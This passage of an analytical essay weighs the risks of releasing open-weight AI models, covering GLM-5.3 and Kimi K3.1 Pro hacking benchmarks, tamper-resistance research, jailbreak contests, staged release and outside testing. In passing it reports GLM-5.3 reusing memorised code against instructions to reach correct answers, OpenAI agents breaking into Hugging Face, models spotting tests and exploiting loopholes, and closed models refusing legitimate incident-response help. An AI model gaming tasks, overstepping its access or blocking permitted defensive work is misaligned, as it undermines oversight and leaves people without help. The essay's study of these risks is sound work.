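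Moonshot then measured how much difference this made, which developers rarely do in public. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that its in-house test covers recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model has three attempts to write an exploit for each one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

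| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without them, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points, so the cuts prevented only about one-sixth of the gain, or 9.5 points. The model Moonshot decided to release still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

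There are two likely reasons this worked less well than filtering biology did. O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous text before their models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which already had some hacking skill. Writing exploits also depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to improve. A model can program well without any knowledge of virology, but it's hard to see how one could understand a program thoroughly without being able to work out how it fails.

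The scores are for the model as released. Checking whether the reduction lasts would require a test like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran, with further training on the missing material. An attacker may not think the lost performance is worth restoring, since the difference was only 9.5 points.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This commitment is relative to closed models and sets no fixed limit on what the model can do, so it allows more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. It also treats open and closed models as equivalent, although a company can monitor and block people who use its closed model to attack others.

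### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model further to try to make its safeguards harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activations when a prompt is dangerous, so that the model can't form a useful answer, and leaves them alone when the prompt is ordinary. Other methods simulate tampering during training to teach the model to withstand it.

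None of these methods is reliable. *Open Technical Problems* (2026) concludes that people can undo the safeguards of any model "with enough fine-tuning on enough data". Inventors of new defences often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test them, even the best defences hold for only a few hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure for methods meant to make a model forget. Some defences last longer, but they tend to damage the model's general knowledge and the quality of its writing.

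Combining defences helps somewhat. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information from a document they were given, and circuit breaking made this harder. But no defence they tried, alone or combined with others, withstood a combination of attacks.

*Open Technical Problems* therefore sets a more modest goal of making harmful changes expensive enough to discourage most people. That could help against careless or poorly funded attackers. It helps much less against the most extreme harms, because one skilled person can alter a model and share the result with everyone else.

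This research is also a small success for the many-eyes argument. Outsiders checked the developers' claims, found the defences weaker than advertised, and published the result. As with other flaws in weights, the findings are likely to improve only future models.

Developers have rarely used these tests. *Open Technical Problems* found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported before release how dangerous it became after hostile fine-tuning. For the others, outsiders know at most how the model behaves with its safeguards intact, and testing it in that state would miss most of the danger the objection describes.

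### How much does a release add?

A capability can be dangerous and irreversible without making the world much more dangerous. If attackers can already do the same thing with a search engine, another open model or an older tool, a new release gives them little. The harm that a release adds beyond closed models and existing tools is its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

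1. Describe the threat, including who would use the model, how, and against whom.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A study might show that an open model can correctly describe a dangerous virus. If a library has the same description, the researchers would also need to compare people who have the model with people who have only the library to assess the risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues examined research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it skipped steps like this. They concluded that in many areas the evidence was too weak to say how much risk open models added.

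That was a fair criticism of the research in early 2024, and it shows that irreversibility alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. But a lack of evidence of added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small, and the models have changed a great deal since then. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

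These results still support part of the marginal-risk reply, because the closed models were clearly better. They also show that anyone with suitable hardware could now download a model that completes half of a long attack. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 with a far higher score on Moonshot's exploit test, so an assessment based on K3 was soon out of date.

The added harm is already occurring in some areas. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Later patches from the original developers will not reach the people who use these modified versions.

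Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but governments also have to consider the combined risk of successive releases. K3.1 Pro's marginal risk may be small, because it scored lower on Moonshot's test than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which people could already download. But suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each raises the best open model's score on a hacking test by 5 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that its own release adds little, although together they have added 50 percentage points.

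### Theft and imitation of closed models

Withholding a model's weights works only as long as they don't leak. The industry's open letter warns that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but a week later the weights were publicly available. Seger and colleagues, who describe this leak, expected leaks to be frequent because the files are easy to copy and share.

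A stolen model is as hard to recall as a released one. If only the thieves have it, the public also misses the benefits of outside review. The risk of theft is a strong reason to improve security at AI companies and not to assume that a closed model is safe, but it's a weaker reason to release the weights. A theft might never happen, and thieves may keep a valuable model to themselves, whereas a public release gives it to everyone who wants it.

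Developers can imitate a closed model without its weights by training their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Amodei says that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones, and he wants governments to crack down on it.

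Distillation may not copy every capability equally well. The Decoder suggests that K3 was much better at general programming than at hacking because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks. If so, the answers an imitator could collect would contain few such attacks. The filters would then protect the public both by refusing attackers' requests and by keeping the skill out of models trained on the answers.

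This protection doesn't seem to last long. K3.1 Pro became much better at writing exploits within a few months, even though Moonshot was trying to limit the improvement. Once a model programs well enough, it can apparently learn to write exploits through further training, without examples from a closed model. Theft and imitation therefore prevent the developers of closed models from controlling a capability indefinitely, but the developers may still have some control while their lead lasts.

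### Does withholding a model only cause a delay?

That lead is short. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. If a company withholds a dangerous model in January and somebody else releases a similar one in July, withholding it has delayed the danger by six months.

A six-month delay can be useful. Rescorla argued similarly that harm from software vulnerabilities is better suffered later than now, and a delay may also prevent some of the harm. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month while few outsiders had access to a model like Mythos Preview. An attacker who gets such a model six months later will find fewer of those bugs. For a biological weapon, the same delay might help very little if the defence takes years. A developer who withholds a model therefore has to explain what people will do with the extra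 time.

The reply is also stronger for a single company than for all of them together. Each developer can say that withholding its model would be pointless because a rival will soon release a similar one, but the lead of closed models is short partly because companies keep releasing strong open ones. If every capable developer agreed to hold back a certain kind of model, the delay before an open version appeared could be much longer, lasting until somebody outside the agreement could afford to train one or someone stole one.

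Such an agreement would have to include China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from. Amodei accepts that testing before release would need to be global to work, and thinks cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be in danger too. The Chinese government also seems concerned about hacking. Baptista reports that in October 2026, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Publishing an open-weight model with these skills makes it available in every country, so the proposal's effect on open releases will depend on whether officials treat publication as an export.

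## Can society defend itself instead of patching the model?

Society can often defend itself against a model's hacking skills, because software makers can fix the programs it would attack and can use similar models to find the flaws. This works well for products whose makers can get updates to most users within days, but poorly for programs and devices that nobody maintains. Society is least able to defend itself this way against biological weapons, because a defence may take a year or more to develop and deliver.

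An article in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends that they spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and company systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

Nobody can take back released weights, but defenders can stop some attacks without finding or altering the attackers' copies of the model. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, attacks that depend on the flaw stop working on every updated browser, whichever model wrote them. Defenders have to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the best evidence on whether they can comes from the release of GLM-5.3.

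### Z.ai's two-week delay

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model improved at writing exploits more than Z.ai had planned because training also rewarded it for exploiting the vulnerabilities it found.

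According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another company with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on them, whether or not Z.ai released its own result.

During the delay, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3. Z.ai presented the coming release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

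*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it wasn't a neutral observer, but the delay does seem to have been new.

Two weeks is enough time for a well-staffed software maker to fix some urgent flaws, but it is short for volunteers, who usually get 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and their restrictions have no fixed end date.

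Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so downloaded copies run without those systems.

Cornelißen thought in August that outsiders couldn't judge what the delay had achieved. Later tests suggest it did little for the safeguards. Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) that the released model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks that the testing company Irregular asked it to carry out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got around the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

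### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai published scores for finding vulnerabilities and for turning them into working attacks. Baptista and Chen compare some of them with Z.ai's figures for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and confirming them (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
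| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. That is better for defenders than the reverse, because they can usually fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it. But GLM-5.3 was far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier.

Outside tests confirm that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. Fasano and colleagues quote a 17 September assessment in which the US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on the one before. It completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

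The most worrying comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and anyone could now download a model that did about as well on this task.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous. Its choice of test may also have favoured its argument, since a model can match another at browser exploits and trail it on other tasks. But the results from CAISI and Irregular support the same conclusion, and neither sells a rival model.

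Part of GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws may come from memory. In another test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what changed, but that won't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular told the model not to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. High scores on familiar code may therefore exaggerate how well the model would search code it had never seen.

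The many-eyes argument relies on people reading published code. Publishing a program may also make AI models better at searching it for bugs, because developers train models on public code and the models memorise some of it. Attackers and defenders can both use those models. Better searching would raise Anderson's λ, the factor by which access to the source speeds up a search.

Running GLM-5.3 requires a powerful machine. Its roughly 753 billion weights take up 1,508 GB in full, and even the most compressed version needs 217 GB and loses a lot of quality. Cornelißen calculates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a 467 GB version. He argues that an attacker who can afford this could already have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release lowers the barrier less than headlines suggest. But the closed model's developer could block that attacker. Attackers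 also don't need their own powerful machine, because online services rent out GLM-5.3.

### How much time do defenders get?

Closed models have usually acquired hacking skills some months before open ones. If developers share those closed models with defenders, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, the defenders can use the interval to find and fix flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the interval at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

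AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that normally need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated networks. In one that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

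The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so these results don't show how GLM-5.2 would do against a well-defended company. They can still be used to compare models, though AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later tested GLM-5.3 itself. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates cover different models and use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

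Epoch AI's estimate also implies that GLM-5.3 was not yet as good as Mythos Preview overall, since six to seven months before August was January or February, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. For browser exploits, however, Anthropic's results suggest a gap of less than five months, the time between that announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders can't safely plan around the average gap if attackers need only one skill.

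A head start of a few months helps more when defenders work quickly. If a model could find 200 serious flaws in a program and the developers fixed 40 a month, they would finish in five months. If open models caught up after three months, attackers could still find the remaining 80. A volunteer project that fixed five a month would have 175 left even after five months, so the head start would have made little difference.

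The head start also helps only those who can use the stronger model. Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing included about 200 organisations, a tiny fraction of those that write or run software. The others benefit when a participant fixes software they use, but perhaps nobody has searched the programs they wrote themselves for vulnerabilities.

Open models can be much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at that price a small company could afford to test its own network many times, and a criminal could try many more targets.

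### When a public fix helps attackers

Even a fix made promptly can help attackers if they see it before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of Firefox's patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can see a code change before it is released in a new version.

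The experiment imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, the model could use only information that was public when that version came out, and it worked in an offline copy of the software. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per version.

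That price doesn't include the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, mostly on building a realistic environment and on preliminary tests. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that. A new attacker would have to do some of this preparation too, so the first attack would cost considerably more than $1,000. But the attacker could then reuse the work against later versions or share it with others.

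None of the companies that ran the model for Ament and colleagues, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise their activity looked the same as a real attack. These companies could at least have monitored their customers, whereas an attacker with the weights could run the model without them.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. But most of Chrome's code is open too, so the failure does show that GLM-5.3 can't break into every well-defended program whose fixes are public.

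Firefox's other defences also meant that a flaw Mozilla had just fixed was not enough to attack the most recent versions. All the successful attacks on those versions relied on a separate, unpublished vulnerability as well. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The patch should make similar attacks harder. Outsiders using an open-weight model had found a serious flaw in an open-source program and got it fixed, much as the many-eyes argument predicts.

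Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Suppose a fix becomes public seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to write an exploit. The attacker then has five days to use the exploit. If the browser maker cuts the gap to two days, the exploit is ready just as the update arrives, so it works only on people who are slow to install the update.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the main release more quickly. Without such precautions, the public record that lets volunteers check a repair also gives attackers a list of flaws to try on anyone who hasn't updated. Hiding a fix departs from the openness that Raymond praised, but only briefly, and reviewers can still examine the change afterwards.

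Closed software has some protection here, but it probably won't last. Ament and colleagues cite an Anthropic demonstration in which Mythos, without seeing the source code, worked out what Windows updates had fixed. They haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow.

Faster exploit writing also changes Rescorla's calculation of whether to look for flaws and disclose them. In the earlier example, disclosure was worthwhile only if an attacker had at least a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw independently. If faster exploit writing doubled the harm from public exploitation, that threshold would rise to 80 percent. But attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 are more likely to find the flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for disclosure. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open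 models favour attack or defence overall.

### When closed models refuse to help

A model's safeguards can also hinder defenders when they work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the staff's requests for help with the investigation. The staff turned to an open model, which Axios reports was GLM-5.2.

The refusals are understandable because someone investigating an attack has to ask what the malicious commands do and what the intruder might try next, and an attacker might ask the same questions. A filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Blocking both hurts the defender, who has much less time than the attacker to find another tool because the intruders may still be inside.

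In August, a commercial model similarly refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software. Cornelißen cites this case as evidence of what GLM-5.3 changes for defenders, who can run the model on their own hardware, where no provider can block the analysis. Self-hosting also keeps the data private, as AISI notes, which is useful when attack logs contain passwords or customers' details.

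The Hugging Face incident supports giving defenders a model they control, but it's weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was enough for the investigation, and it scored less than half as high as GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. Developers of closed models could also reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, although small organisations may not think to apply until they need help.

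Keeping weights closed didn't prevent this attack, since the intruders were OpenAI's own models, though OpenAI could at least shut them down.

### Has the damage been manageable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicted in early autumn 2026 that society would cope with open models as capable as Mythos. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but that the increase would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

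Lambert was responding to much more alarming forecasts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman's wording is close to Lambert's forecast, though Brockman meant it as a warning.

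In October, companies and open-source projects disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his forecast in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was now "nervous", and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe. He also conceded that "fine" would be the wrong word for anyone who hadn't expected such turbulence.

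The known damage is still hard to interpret. Lambert cites reporting that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts. Lambert thought the chaos had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products. None of this shows that the attackers used an open-weight model, or that the incidents wouldn't have happened without GLM-5.3.

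A disclosed vulnerability also hasn't necessarily been used in a break-in. Defenders may have found many of October's vulnerabilities by searching harder, in which case the rise is partly good news. Even a working exploit doesn't harm anyone by itself. Lambert points out that an attacker using the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it.

Two months is also a short time for harm to come to light. Attackers need time to learn what a new model can do, and victims may not discover a break-in for months, if at all. The lack of public evidence of harm in September was therefore only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was doing little.

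Lambert's claim about April is harder to test than his claim about GLM-5.3. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for nearly five months. If the autumn was manageable, that may be because the fears were exaggerated or because the head start worked. Only the first explanation supports the view that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview's weights in April, and the events since August can't distinguish between the two.

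They do count against the most extreme prediction about the model that was released. By the end of October, an open-weight model with skills close to Mythos Preview's had been available for two months, and the internet was still working. The burden had fallen mainly on the people who had to find and install patches, which is roughly what we would expect if the case for defending society is right.

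### Why biological weapons are different

The same confidence doesn't carry over to biological weapons, because nobody can update people's immune systems the way Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox and send the update to most of its users within days.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took days to design, 11 months to test and manufacture, and much longer to deliver to most of the world. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and US government scientists had settled on the vaccine's design. They could work this fast because they had studied related viruses for years. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after the company had tested it on tens of thousands of people. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 1.8 million people, according to official counts.

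AI models might speed up vaccine design further, but design was already the fastest part. Trials take longer because researchers have to wait to see whether people fall ill, whereas a software developer can run thousands of automatic tests on a patch overnight. The developer can also withdraw the patch the next day if it causes trouble, but nobody can withdraw a vaccine dose after giving it.

A head start is also worth less against a biological attack. Suppose defenders learn what they must protect *H* months before attackers can exploit it, and the defence takes *D* months to deliver. People are then exposed for *D* − *H* months, or not at all if *H* is larger. If defenders find a flaw in Firefox five months early and fix it in one, nobody is exposed. With a new virus, defenders may not learn which vaccine they need until the attack begins. *H* is then zero, and people are exposed for all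 of *D*, which was 11 months for the first people to receive Moderna's vaccine outside a trial.

Defenders can use a head start to prepare in more general ways. An attacker would need materials and laboratory skills that a model can't supply by itself, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new diseases. These measures might make an attack less likely or slow its spread, but they take years to introduce widely, and none removes the weakness the way a patch removes a bug.

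Mistakes are also harder to reverse in biology than in computer security. A company can restore its files from a backup after many cyberattacks, and even a damaging attack gives other companies a chance to fix the same flaw. A contagious virus can keep spreading while scientists are still identifying it.

Some software is nearly as hard to fix as people are to vaccinate. A pump controller in a water plant may have no automatic updates, and its maker may no longer exist. If a model could find flaws in thousands of such devices, replacing them might take longer than developing a vaccine. An attack on a hospital or power grid can also kill people before anyone restores the system. The case for repairing targets instead of restricting models is therefore strong for browsers and cloud services, but not for everything that runs on software.

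O'Brien and colleagues had more success filtering knowledge of biological threats out of small models than Moonshot had in limiting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. If the filtering results hold for larger models, developers could withhold dangerous knowledge most easily in biology, the field where society would find it hardest to defend itself.

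## Could many researchers examine a model without its weights being public?

A developer can let thousands of people test a closed model by sending it prompts and studying its answers. But very few outsiders get to examine its internals, and the developer usually chooses them. If review under these conditions worked as well as review with public weights, society could have the benefit of many eyes without an irreversible release.

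### Testing through the app or online service

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a closed model. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to that year's *International AI Safety Report*. Some of them come across flaws such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery in ordinary use.

Other people look for flaws on purpose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of studies in which outsiders found flaws in models that companies had already released. Some testers got around safeguards by writing in less common languages, and others removed them through the companies' own fine-tuning services, in ways the companies couldn't detect.

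When a chatbot refuses a request, these testers often can't tell whether the model declined, a filter blocked the request, or the interface cut off the answer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adds that testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and that their choice reflects their own assumptions.

### Rewards for reported flaws

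Companies can attract more testers by paying people who find flaws. Between April 2023 and March 2026, OpenAI rewarded people for reporting 409 security vulnerabilities in its products (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). It has since raised the top payment to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

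The rules are tighter for flaws in a model's behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying members of the public for finding safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify, because OpenAI handles them through private programmes. One of these pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the model's safeguards on a whole set of biology test questions. OpenAI selects the participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

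Anthropic has tested new filters for Claude with both an invited group and an open contest. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. In February 2025, it let anyone attack a later version for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

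This doesn't show that the public is better at testing than an invited group. The filters were different, and the open contest had an automatic grader that told people at once whether an answer counted. The larger number of people could also explain the result. If one tester in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is about a 58 percent chance, (338/339)<sup>183</sup>, that nobody in a group of 183 can. So if a group that size finds no universal jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that a safeguard works.

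Larger contests are possible. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute invited the public to make 22 models misbehave while working as agents. Over a month, people made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000.

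These numbers show that many people will test models whose weights they don't have. But the contests reveal only the kinds of flaws that a prompt can trigger and that the organisers decide to reward. A contest about chemical weapons is unlikely to uncover a bias like the one CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1.

### Deeper access for approved researchers

A company can give selected researchers more than the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues describe two further levels of access. With grey-box access, researchers can fine-tune the model, see how likely it was to choose each word, and read more about how the company trained it. White-box access, as they define it, also covers the training data and the company's own test results.

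Approved researchers could therefore learn more than people who download an open-weight model, which usually comes without its training data. If DeepSeek gave a few researchers its data, they might be able to find the cause of that bias. A developer can also share records that don't come with the model's weights. For instance, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups studied aggregate data on how people use Claude.

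In practice, companies seldom go that far. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Among the exceptions, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to upcoming models.

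Companies have good reason to be careful, since each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list dangers such as theft, stolen passwords, and access that continues after a project ends. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week of its release to approved researchers.

Researchers don't always need a copy of the weights, because a company can let them work on its own premises or computers. For *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and compared the kinds of access that published safety studies had used. They found that too little access frequently limited research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. They therefore recommended online services that would let researchers do more than ordinary customers while the model stayed on the company's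 machines.

### Testing by government institutes

Governments can examine models before the public gets them. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its US counterpart, CAISI, has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. Some companies have shown government testers internal documents and a model's full written reasoning. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* mentions that government researchers found many previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

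A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, and it can keep its tests secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them. But secrecy prevents other people from checking the results, and politicians can change what the institute looks for. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including flaws in foreign models. An institute with that task has less reason to investigate, say, whether an American model gives some patients worse medical advice.

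Testing before release has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests and recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few trusted users and widens access as it learns more about the model's safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends this for open-weight models because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model.

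Project Glasswing was a staged release of a closed model, first to about 50 organisations and later to about 200. These organisations looked mainly for flaws in software, but a developer can also learn about a model's own flaws from such a group. If something had gone wrong, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 lasted only two weeks and ended with public weights, so Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model when outside testers found its safeguards weak. A delay helps only if someone finds the important flaws in that time and the developer is willing to postpone the next stage until it has fixed them.

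### What testers need besides access

Researchers who have access to a model may still be afraid to test it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited tests of most sensitive flaws. A company could close a tester's account without giving a reason, or sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical protections. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised existing images. Some researchers responded to these risks by studying safer, less important problems.

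Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to close their accounts and offers an appeal if it closes one by mistake. Testers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Its promise also could not protect testers from criminal law, which in some countries forbids generating certain images even for research.

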